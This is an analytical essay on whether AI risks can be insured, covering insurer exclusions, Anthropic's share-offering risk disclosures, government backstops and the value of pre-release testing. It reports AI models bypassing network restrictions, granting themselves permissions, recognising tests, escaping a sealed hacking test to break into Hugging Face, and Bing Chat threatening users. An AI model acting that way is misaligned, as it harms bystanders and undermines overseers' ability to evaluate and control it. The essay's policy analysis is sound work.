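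By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies (which cover injury and damage to other people) across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of insurers involved is probably much smaller, because one insurer can file in many states. The count also does not show how many filings regulators approved or how many policies contain the exclusion. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. It considers older exclusions a greater worry for policyholders for now, because those for cyber incidents or professional services can also rule out AI-related claims.

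Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors-and-officers cover, which protects executives from lawsuits. To compare such exclusions with the cover on sale, Leung and colleagues assessed 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions in May 2026. Three people judged each of the 1,430 combinations from public materials. In 969 cases, the product was irrelevant to the threat or there was too little evidence to judge. They classed the other 461 as affirmative cover (243), silent (127) or excluded (91).

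These totals probably overstate how much insurers cover. Leung and colleagues call the 243 an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. They also gave equal weight to every item on their list, which has 14 AI products but only six sets of exclusions. A start-up's policy may have few buyers, while any American insurer that uses Verisk's wording can adopt its exclusions. They counted Berkley's exclusion as excluding 39 threats and Verisk's forms as excluding only three. Verisk's forms could exclude many more, since they apply to losses "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that a court could read broadly.

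Several insurers sell cover for hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, but Leung and colleagues found no product for the losses that would build up across many insurers if a shared foundation model failed. We would expect this gap if Gen Re's argument is right.

A companion study fits the argument less well. It matched the 55 threats to 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents and found little relation between how often a threat occurs and how many products cover it. Fraud with deepfakes (fake recordings of real people) was the most frequent recent threat, and three products covered it. Seven products covered model drift, a model's gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from its training data, although it had no recorded incidents. If insurers simply avoided risks without a record, drift should have been harder to insure than deepfake fraud. But slow declines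 in accuracy rarely make the news, and the reinsurer Munich Re, which has covered drift since 2018, may have records that it doesn't publish.

### What frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can buy the same general liability and cyber policies as other large firms, but specialist AI cover is small for companies of their size. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Leung and colleagues list a $50 million policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and a $25 million policy from Armilla, both new specialist firms.

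OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance cover is unusually large. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing 2025 reporting by the Financial Times, says OpenAI was also considering self-insurance. It would then pay claims out of the roughly $60 billion it had from investors.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist insurers also told the paper that these companies were accumulating tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars in potential liabilities. People who sell AI insurance have a financial interest in such estimates. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is firmer evidence of a shortfall in cover, because the company's insurance did not pay all of it (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s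 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

A frontier developer can often do without insurance for losses of that size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures from the company's filing that show $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. That would pay for the copyright settlement more than 80 times over, although Anthropic has also committed to about $450 billion of cloud-computing contracts over the next seven to ten years. A $50 million policy adds little protection for a company with such reserves, but it may still be worth buying because it shows investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the company's models and is willing to risk some money on them.

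### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover the harm (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic therefore expects that insurers may lack both the money and the knowledge to provide this cover.

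The warning extends beyond catastrophes. According to National Law Review, Anthropic calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to get some kinds of cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers adds that Anthropic's directors-and-officers insurance is becoming more expensive.

Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without any maximum. An insurer that followed Gen Re would never make such a promise. But Leung and colleagues describe AI providers' indemnities as narrow, with claims over copyright and model outputs as the main example, so Anthropic's may cover only a few kinds of loss.

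The filing also bears on whether anyone could estimate the odds. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of a model, as Bloomberg Law quotes it, and reports that models have bypassed network restrictions and given themselves unauthorised permissions. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic said that models may detect when they are being tested and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to a Reuters report cited in the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

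If a model can recognise when it is being tested, test results could mislead an insurer that used them in place of a claims record. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. A million recognised tests would show no failures, and an insurer relying on them would conclude that the true rate was almost certainly below 1 in 300,000. More tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident of the wrong answer. This ignorance is epistemic, because better tests could remove it, but the developer would have to devise them first.

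Anthropic also warns investors about how one failure could spread. It increasingly uses its own models to build their successors, and CBS News reports its concern that this could copy flaws into later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate". KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes a warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". KSAT also reports that Anthropic expects a serious incident at any frontier developer would hurt its own business, because the public and regulators might turn against the whole industry. An insurer that covered both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore could not treat their losses as independent.

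Companies have good reason to list many risks, because investors may sue over one they left out. Risk factors take up 93 pages of Anthropic's 335-page filing, but Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. The passage on insurance is also hedged with "may" and "potentially", and gives no estimate of how much cover the industry could supply. The passage is better evidence about Anthropic's own knowledge, because a company that wants to sell shares gains little by exaggerating how poorly it can predict its product. An insurer would have to ask the same company for most of its information.

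### The objection that insurers always price with some ignorance

Insurers never know the exact odds, so they charge a loading for parameter risk. Experiments have tested whether underwriters refuse a risk with vague odds or just charge more for it. Refusing a risk also depends on a judgement about its probability. An insurer that would turn down $15,000 to cover a risk but accept $1 million for the same cover has a rough range of probabilities in mind. When Gen Re's own insurer sells policies with the $100,000 sub-limit, it is assuming that the shared attack won't happen every few years.

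How insurers behave also supports the objection. Some cover threats that others exclude, so Leung and colleagues treat many exclusions as choices by particular insurers, not as proof that the threats are uninsurable. Insurers that offer specialist AI policies often use simulation tests to estimate how likely a model is to make errors. National Law Review points out that cyber risk went through the same stages of silent cover and exclusions before insurers built a separate market for it.

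Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more disputes. It will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI. A broker naturally wants more cover to arrange, but Marsh is probably right about disputes. Bloomberg Law warns that broad wording about losses "arising out of" AI could rule out a claim in which AI played only an incidental part. Suppose a delivery driver injures a pedestrian while following a route that an AI system planned. The firm's liability insurer might refuse to pay for an otherwise ordinary road accident.

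Defenders of exclusions and caps can accept that insurers price with some ignorance but argue that a shared loss is different. If ordinary incidents in Gen Re's portfolio hit 4% of policyholders a year instead of 2%, claims would rise to $100 million. The insurer would still have $50 million left before expenses, would notice the error within a year and could raise its prices. If it has misjudged the odds of the shared attack, it may notice nothing for decades and then owe $8 billion at once. A larger pool would not help, because the same attack would hit many policyholders together.

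Leung and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the failure of a shared foundation model, but for different reasons. They argue that the losses would occur at the same time, that the maximum loss grows with the number of users, and that nobody would pay a premium high enough to cover it. They think insurers can partly assess the probability, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of past failures.

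Gen Re's figures illustrate the point about the premium. Suppose the insurer knew that the shared attack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss on each of the 4,000 exposed policies would be only $2,000 a year. But to be sure of paying, the insurer would need access to $8 billion. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, it would cost $400 million, or $100,000 per exposed policy, compared with an average premium of $15,000. The cost would be lower if the same capital also backed unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, but knowing the odds would not eliminate it.

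Ignorance is therefore only part of the case for refusing such a loss. Knowing the odds would not make full cover affordable, and an insurer that doesn't know them can still offer cover if the cap is low enough. The argument supports capping losses from a shared failure much better than it supports excluding everything that involves AI. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination and drift meet all six of their criteria for insurability, which they condensed from Berliner's. That may be a little generous, since a bad update to a widely used model could cause hallucinations at thousands of firms in the same week. An insurer could deal with this by covering each firm's ordinary errors up to the normal limit and applying a sub-limit to errors from a common update.

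## The view that society should arrange to pay for harms it cannot foresee

When an insurer caps or excludes a loss, the uncovered loss falls on the firm that bought the policy, its customers, or unrelated third parties. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Howell (2024) argues that governments should prepare ways to compensate these people. She believes that current AI safety rules can't prevent harms that nobody foresees, and that insurance arrangements to deal with the consequences are a more constructive policy.

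### Howell's argument

Engineers and regulators usually manage risk by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious each item is, and then trying to reduce the worst risks. Howell points out that this method needs both the list and the estimates.

She argues that generative AI allows neither. Older software followed rules written by a programmer, so a tester could check whether it did what it was supposed to do. A generative model's output is endlessly varied, and the societies that use it are complex and unpredictable. In Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), an interview published five months before her report, she pointed out that a new medicine mostly endangers the people who take it, while the developer of an open-source model may not even know who is using it, since anyone can download and alter it.

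Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns about the technology, and that policy should include ways to remedy it. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes her suggestion that regulators consider "an insurance fund or funds", possibly at an international level. She prefers rules for particular uses of AI to general ones, and sees some benefit in letting independent experts examine developers' models and training data.

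She also thinks that early rules can themselves do damage. Her example is the law that once made a man with a flag walk in front of every car. As she tells it, lawmakers feared speed because runaway horses had hurt people, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag, so they were unprepared for fast cars when it was no longer used.

### Prevention without a list of harms

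Howell is right that a regulator can't set a limit on a failure nobody has imagined. But many AI harms are already familiar, such as false statements, biased decisions and deepfakes, and that is no reason to drop rules against those.

Prevention doesn't always require foreseeing the specific harm either. A fire door slows a fire whatever started it. Similarly, a developer can limit the damage from faults it hasn't thought of by releasing a model to 1,000 customers before releasing it to a million, or by being able to withdraw a faulty model within minutes. Howell could reply that such precautions delay the benefits of AI. They may, so each precaution has to be weighed against the delay it causes, but the delay doesn't show that no precaution can work.

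An incident in July 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no contract with OpenAI. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the wider community's defences, and OpenAI had not agreed. Nobody had arranged beforehand how to compensate a bystander for this kind of harm, which is Howell's concern. But a better-sealed test could have prevented the break-in even if nobody had guessed which company the models would attack.

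Compensation has one advantage over prevention: a fund can promise to pay for injuries, lost earnings or damaged property without predicting how they will happen, because it can investigate afterwards. It still needs a rule for deciding which losses count as AI losses, and that rule will be hard to write if most firms use AI for something, as the example of the delivery driver on an AI-planned route showed.

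Howell's argument also relies on society learning from harms that it can survive and that money can compensate, which excludes some of the worst harms. She told Pethokoukis that researchers at Stanford had counted only 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny number given how many people used the technology. CSIS reports that the Stanford AI Index counted 362 in 2025. Neither count is strong evidence either way, because use of AI grew over the same period, many harms never reach a database, and a count gives a chatbot's rude reply the same weight as a death. Howell's premises support preparing compensation alongside prevention better than they support preferring compensation to prevention.

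### Paying without knowing the odds

The most obvious objection is that private insurers need the knowledge that Howell believes is missing. She criticises risk-management regimes because they "presume knowledge of outcomes that is just not available", but an insurer that calculates a premium from expected losses presumes much the same knowledge. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that restricted access to the newest models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

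A public fund can avoid this problem because a government can raise the money after the loss. A private insurer offering full cover against Gen Re's imagined coding-assistant attack would need access to $8 billion every year, whether or not the attack came. A government could borrow the $8 billion after the attack at 4% interest and repay it over 20 years with a levy of about $590 million a year on AI companies. It wouldn't need to know the odds of the attack to do this, and nobody would pay if the attack never happened.

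Howell wondered in her interview whether strict regulation already creates a crude version of such a fund. Only wealthy firms can afford to comply with it, and those firms could also pay for any damage. But she objected that this puts the whole cost on a few developers, when AI would benefit everyone and society might reasonably bear some of the risk.

Other writers propose public funds because liability law has gaps. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) argues that existing law can't assign responsibility for harm that nobody could have foreseen. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three policies for harms by AI agents: ordinary lawsuits (the stick), immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept audits and disclose information (the carrot), and no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who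 was to blame (the net). Tran adds that national liability regimes suit AI poorly because its suppliers and victims are often in different countries. This favours Howell's idea of an international fund, although governments would first have to agree on who pays into it.

All these funds could compensate victims even if nobody knew the odds of harm. A premium based on risk can also help prevent harm, because it gives the customer a reason to reduce the risk. A fund gives no such reason to a developer that will owe the same levy however careless it is, and it subsidizes a developer that owes nothing.

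### Trout's public insurer

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a public scheme that would charge for risk. He starts from the fact that a court can't collect more money than a company has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss to society is $5 billion, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $500 million. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would save society $2.5 billion on average but the developer only $250 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

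Trout would have the government cover these losses and charge developers a fee for the risk. Any developer that uses more than a set amount of computing to train a model would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. In the example, a fee equal to society's expected loss would be $5 billion. The safety measure would cut that fee by $2.5 billion, so the developer would gain by spending $1 billion on the measure. Trout wants the government to cover developers directly, rather than reinsure their insurers, so that the fee falls on the companies that control the risk. He would also make developers alone liable for such disasters, whether or not they were at fault.

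A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts would estimate the odds in a regular survey. The experts would include the developers' staff, who know the most about the models but would like the fees to be low. Trout therefore relies on a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec devised to reward honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check.

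Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say that the chance of a disaster is above 1%, but the typical prediction was 25%. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or 0.47, while the opposite answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or −0.22. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others realise, so each expert can expect to score best by answering honestly, provided they believe that most of the others will too.

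A developer facing a large fee might still lie. Trout suggests making the rewards much bigger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Ignoring them would remove the developer's reason to understate its own risk, but could leave it a reason to overstate its rivals' risk. He would also make sure most respondents had no stake in the result, and would fine experts who collude. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

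Even an honest survey only collects what the experts believe. If they think a $100 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance, the matching fee is $1 billion, but if they think the chance is 1 in 100,000, the fee is $1 million. Trout's scheme has the same problem that stops private insurers, but a mistake does less damage. A private insurer that charges $1 million when the right fee was $1 billion may go bankrupt. A government can make up the difference from taxes, although the low fee would have led developers to take too little care in the meantime.

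Even if the experts misjudge the overall level of risk, fees could still encourage safer practices, provided the experts know which practices are safer and the fees depend on them. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power. If it depended on nothing else, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for a model of the same size. He also refers to individualised fees, and the incentive to take care would have to come from those.

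Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing to add public money to developers' contributions. The formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the total. If one developer gives $9 million to a project, the project gets $9 million and no public money. If nine developers give $1 million each, it gets $81 million, of which the government pays $72 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful but no single developer would have enough reason to fund. A company could get more public money by posing as several developers, and Trout recognises that the scheme would need protection against fraud.

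### Why a government might promise in advance

Trout objects to governments waiting until after a disaster to decide whether to help, because everyone already expects them to help. A government can't credibly threaten to leave disaster victims with nothing or to let a critical industry collapse, so it acts as an insurer that collects no premiums. Developers and their investors have less reason to be careful because they can count on a rescue.

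If the government promises protection in advance, it can charge for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists other things it could ask for in return, such as better security and more openness about models. The government could also give insurers information they can't get elsewhere, such as summary scores from its classified tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Trout wrote this later report at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company sells AI insurance, which would probably be easier if the government took on the largest losses.

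None of this would help with a disaster so large that the government couldn't pay either. Trout concedes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks. A fee could still discourage developers from running such a risk because they would pay it beforehand, but it would then act as a tax rather than insurance.

### The nuclear scheme

The model for many of these proposals is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957. According to CSIS, private insurers had made clear that they would not insure commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. Congress has kept renewing the act, most recently until 2065.

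The act divides the cost of an accident into layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, and the operators of all the country's reactors share the next layer, wherever the accident happened. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion. Since 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has capped what an operator can owe at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, or about $15 billion for 95 reactors. The operators pay their shares after an accident, so no fund holds this money in advance.

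The government is the last layer, but its commitment is vague. The act caps the operators' liability at the sum of the first two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for the rest. If an accident caused $20 billion of damage, insurers would pay $500 million, operators would pay about $15 billion, and Congress would have to find a way to cover the remaining $4.5 billion.

The second layer shows that an industry can promise a large sum without agreeing on the odds of needing it, but it is less effective at rewarding care. An operator with one reactor owes the same $158 million whether the accident happens at its own plant or across the country. This gives it a reason to monitor other operators but, beyond the loss of the plant itself, little extra reason to prevent an accident at its own.

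Government fees did not reward care either. Trout notes that the government charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. An operator could reduce the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by training its staff better or replacing a worn valve.

Trout and colleagues report that the act has brought the government a modest net profit, but it could still be subsidizing nuclear operators. Suppose the guarantee has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of costing the government $100 billion. The guarantee is then worth $10 million a year, yet there is a 99% chance that the government will pay nothing for a century. If it charged operators only $1 million a year, it would almost certainly show a profit over that century while giving them $9 million a year of free protection. Whether the act contains a subsidy depends on the odds of a very large accident, which can't be estimated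 from the government's accounts until one happens.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

American insurers were silently exposed to terrorism before 11 September 2001, much as many are to AI now. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks, including lost economic output, at about $150 billion in 2026 prices. Lives lost account for $14 billion of this and property for $42 billion. They attribute the rest, over 60% of the total, mostly to fear and its effects on consumer behaviour.

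Supporters of this view argue that insurers made the damage from the September 11 attacks worse. After the attacks, property premiums rose by 5% and insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks had often made insurance a condition of their loans, so borrowers could no longer meet the terms. Major construction projects stopped, and the loss of cover grounded commercial flights. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown came from missing insurance and how much from fear, because both began in the same weeks.

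Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made the government a reinsurer of large terrorism losses. Under the terms it set in 2019, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of policy covered. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year for insurers and government. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $2 billion in terrorism losses would pay $200 million plus a fifth of the other $1.8 billion, or $560 million, and the government would pay the remaining $1.44 billion.

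The promise worked in that insurers began to sell terrorism cover again. But the government charges them nothing in advance for the promise, although it can recover some of its costs afterwards through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the scheme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. CSIS repeats the warning but relies on the same report, so it adds no independent evidence. The mechanism is plausible, because an insurer that pays only a fifth of its losses above a certain point has less reason to avoid insuring too many buildings in one district, or to insist that their owners improve security.

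### Proposals for an AI backstop

A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. CSIS recommended one for AI in September 2026. Some passages of its paper refer to a scheme like the terrorism act, but CSIS favours the nuclear model in its final recommendation, because that model makes the industry pay before taxpayers do. Its rough figures, taken from Trout and colleagues, are about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

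| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorism (2019 terms) | Proposed AI backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays first | Private insurers, about $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20% of a year's premiums | Private cover, about $500 million |
| Pays next | All reactor operators together, about $15 billion | Government 80%, insurer 20%, within a $100 billion annual limit | AI industry together, low tens of billions of dollars |
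| Above that | Congress decides | Congress decides | Federal government |

CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop but introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because Congress couldn't otherwise judge how large the layers should be. This weakens the claim that a government can run a public scheme without estimating the odds. It can promise to pay without an estimate, but it needs one to decide how much of the cost the industry should bear.

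The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. CSIS suggests specifying the kind of model failure, a minimum total loss and the official who certifies that both conditions hold. It cites the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war freed its insurers from paying about $1.4 billion for the NotPetya cyber-attack of 2017. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Defining the trigger would be especially hard for the harms that interest Howell. If the law lists particular kinds of failure, an unforeseen one may not qualify, and if it covers any large loss involving AI, lawyers will argue about how large a role AI must have played.

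Governments have extended terrorism insurance schemes to digital risks. Pool Re, which Britain created in 1993 after IRA bombings in London, has covered physical damage from cyber-terrorism since 2018, and America's Terrorism Risk Insurance Act applies to cyber-attacks that officials certify as terrorism. The law review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme for AI uses such as health care and self-driving vehicles, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, also on the nuclear model.

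China has a different aim. In March 2026, four of its government bodies issued guidelines for insuring new technologies, with AI among the priorities, and called for a national system of risk reserves. The stated purpose is to speed up adoption, so a subsidy would be consistent with the policy.

Politicians in Washington have recently paid more attention to who should be liable. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks. A week later, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI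 safety, and predicted conflicts over who would pay. Easier lawsuits would increase what developers owe without increasing what they can pay, so they could make the judgment-proof problem more visible but would not solve it.

### The case against a backstop

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about AI insurance will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". As CSIS summarises their argument, existing policies are already paying some AI claims, and a specialist market will grow as one did for cyber risks. If so, a government scheme could take business that private insurers would have accepted. CSIS replies that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never pay out. But a guarantee that never pays out can still change behaviour, by making lenders and developers less afraid of a disaster from the day a government announces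 it. Years without a payment would therefore be weak evidence that the guarantee was harmless, as they are for the nuclear guarantee.

The argument is stronger for ordinary AI claims than for a failure that hits thousands of firms at once. The new cyber insurance market grew by covering mostly separate losses, so similar growth in AI insurance wouldn't necessarily produce cover for billions in losses from a single failure.

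CSIS itself explains why the nuclear model may fit AI badly. The United States has about 100 commercial reactors in known places, under one regulator, and an accident would be easy to recognise. A foundation model is built into the software of thousands of companies. If it failed, the damage might appear as a wrong diagnosis in one place and a rejected loan in another, and tracing both to the same fault could take months.

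The industry's share would also fall on fewer contributors than in the nuclear pool, which spreads about $15 billion over some 95 reactors. If five frontier developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster. Anthropic could pay that out of its cash, but a smaller developer might not be able to. The bill would also come at a bad time, since Anthropic expects that a serious incident at any frontier developer would damage its own business. Collecting part of the money in advance would help, but holding $20 billion for a disaster that might never come would be expensive, for the same reason that private cover is.

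Another objection is that taxpayers shouldn't protect some of the richest companies in the world. Trout would answer that they already do, since a government would step in after a disaster even if it had promised not to. The federal government did intervene after the attacks of 2001, which gives his view some support. But a rescue after a disaster can be limited to victims and let the developer's shareholders lose everything, whereas a backstop that covers the developer's liability protects shareholders too. Congress could compensate victims without protecting shareholders by paying the victims directly and then recovering as much as possible from the developer.

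## The view that the uncertainty should be reduced before the risk is taken

Insurance policies, compensation funds and government backstops determine who pays for a disaster, but they don't reduce uncertainty about the model. If the danger comes from ignorance, the developer could study the model before releasing it, and repair or withhold it if it proved dangerous. That would prevent the disaster, so nobody would have to pay for it.

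### Who argues for learning first

Several economists have reached this view by modelling how society learns about a new technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt technologies like generative AI slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it promises faster growth.

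Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, stress that expansion is hard, and perhaps impossible, to undo. Restraint today therefore "delivers the option value of halting tomorrow" if the news turns out to be bad, and the firm can still expand next year if it doesn't.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either release a model at once or first test it in a sandbox, a controlled trial with limited exposure. The regulator would then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the model. They argue that a tax on the harm a model might do would not achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

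Opponents of regulation also appeal to ignorance. Several members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, argued against a state AI safety bill on the grounds that nobody had yet observed the harms it was meant to prevent. The computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that poor understanding is "a reason to pass regulation", provided the rules produce evidence. They accept that poor understanding can justify waiting before limiting what developers may do with their systems, but they don't think it justifies delaying rules that require developers to register their models, have outsiders assess them and report serious incidents.

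Their main reason is that companies have an incentive not to look for dangers in their products. Lawyers commonly warn firms against writing such dangers down, because opponents could use the document in court. The evidence that sceptics are waiting for may therefore never appear unless the law requires somebody to collect it. Both sides want evidence first, but they disagree about what to allow in the meantime. Newsom would let development continue without new rules until there is evidence of harm, while Guerreiro and colleagues would in some cases hold back a model until it is shown to be safe. Casper and colleagues' rules would mostly produce information without delaying a release.

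### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something before making it. Suppose a developer has a new model that is safe with probability 0.95 and dangerous with probability 0.05. Releasing it would gain society $100 million if it is safe and cost society $3,000 million if it is dangerous. Withholding it would have no gain or loss. Releasing it without a test is worth, on average, 0.95 × $100 million − 0.05 × $3,000 million, or −$55 million.

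Fair insurance, with no loading, would cost $150 million. It would move the risk of the $3,000 million loss from the developer to the insurer, but the total expected value would still be −$55 million. Insurance could still improve the decision. If the loss fell on strangers who couldn't sue, the developer would expect to gain $95 million and would release the model. If the law made it buy cover for those strangers, it would expect to lose $55 million and would withhold the model. Withholding it would avoid a bad bet but would also give up a model that is probably safe.

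If the developer could find out for certain whether the model was safe, it would release the model only if it was, and its expected gain would be 0.95 × $100 million, or $95 million. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to withhold the model and gain nothing, so perfect knowledge is worth $95 million.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of safe ones, and the developer releases a model only if it passes.

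| Model and test result | Probability | Decision | Contribution to expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes | 85.5% | Release | +$85.5 million |
| Safe, wrongly fails | 9.5% | Withhold | 0 |
| Dangerous, fails | 4% | Withhold | 0 |
| Dangerous, wrongly passes | 1% | Release | −$30 million |
| Total | 100% | | +$55.5 million |

The test is worth $55.5 million, so the developer should pay for it if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay. A model that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 30% for one that fails, so most of the models the developer withholds are safe. The developer should still withhold them, because releasing a model is worthwhile only if its chance of being dangerous is below 3.2% (100 divided by 3,100).

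Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that information has value "only if it can affect action". If the test caught fewer than 43% of dangerous models, it would be worth nothing, because even a pass would leave the danger too high and the developer would withhold the model whatever the result. A test can also be worthless because the danger is too small. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a model that failed the test would have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should release it anyway.

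The example treats the 5% as ignorance, which a test could reduce. If it were instead the chance of an accident that could strike any model after release, a test would not help.

### How much real tests reveal

It is hard to tell which side of the 43% line today's tests fall on. A developer can estimate how often a test wrongly fails safe models by trying it on models that people have used for a long time without trouble. To estimate how often the test catches dangerous models, the developer needs models known to be dangerous. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and check whether the test finds it, but accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

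The catch rate also falls if models can recognise a test, as Anthropic warned in a draft of its filing for investors. Suppose the test in the example catches 80% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it and none of those that do. If half of them recognise it, the overall catch rate is 40%, just below the break-even rate. A developer that still assumed 80% would release the model if it passed and expect to gain $55.5 million. It should actually expect to lose $4.5 million, so it would do better to withhold the model without testing it.

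Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, become less informative as models improve. Once every new model gets close to full marks, the scores no longer distinguish between them. If a model completes every task on a hacking benchmark, its developer learns that it has at least the skill those tasks require, but not how much more it has.

A benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. A more capable model could then get a better safety score even if its extra abilities made it more dangerous. They add that developers can fairly easily train a model to stop making openly hostile remarks about a group, while subtler biases remain in its choice of words. Such a model would pass a test for open hostility despite its remaining biases.

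Outsiders could check the developers' results, but few laws give them the right to. When Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States in February 2025, they found that none fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the European Union and South Korea partly required them. Governments may have tightened their rules since then.

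Developers also choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so the next developer to face a similar fault had less to learn from.

A record without accidents can't replace good tests. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before the 1986 disaster, and that these successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 25 on each flight, the shuttle would still have had a 69% chance of completing nine flights safely.

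### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test that led to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was itself an attempt to find out how well OpenAI's agents could hack. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), on 26 August OpenAI published the findings of its investigation and two independent research firms published theirs.

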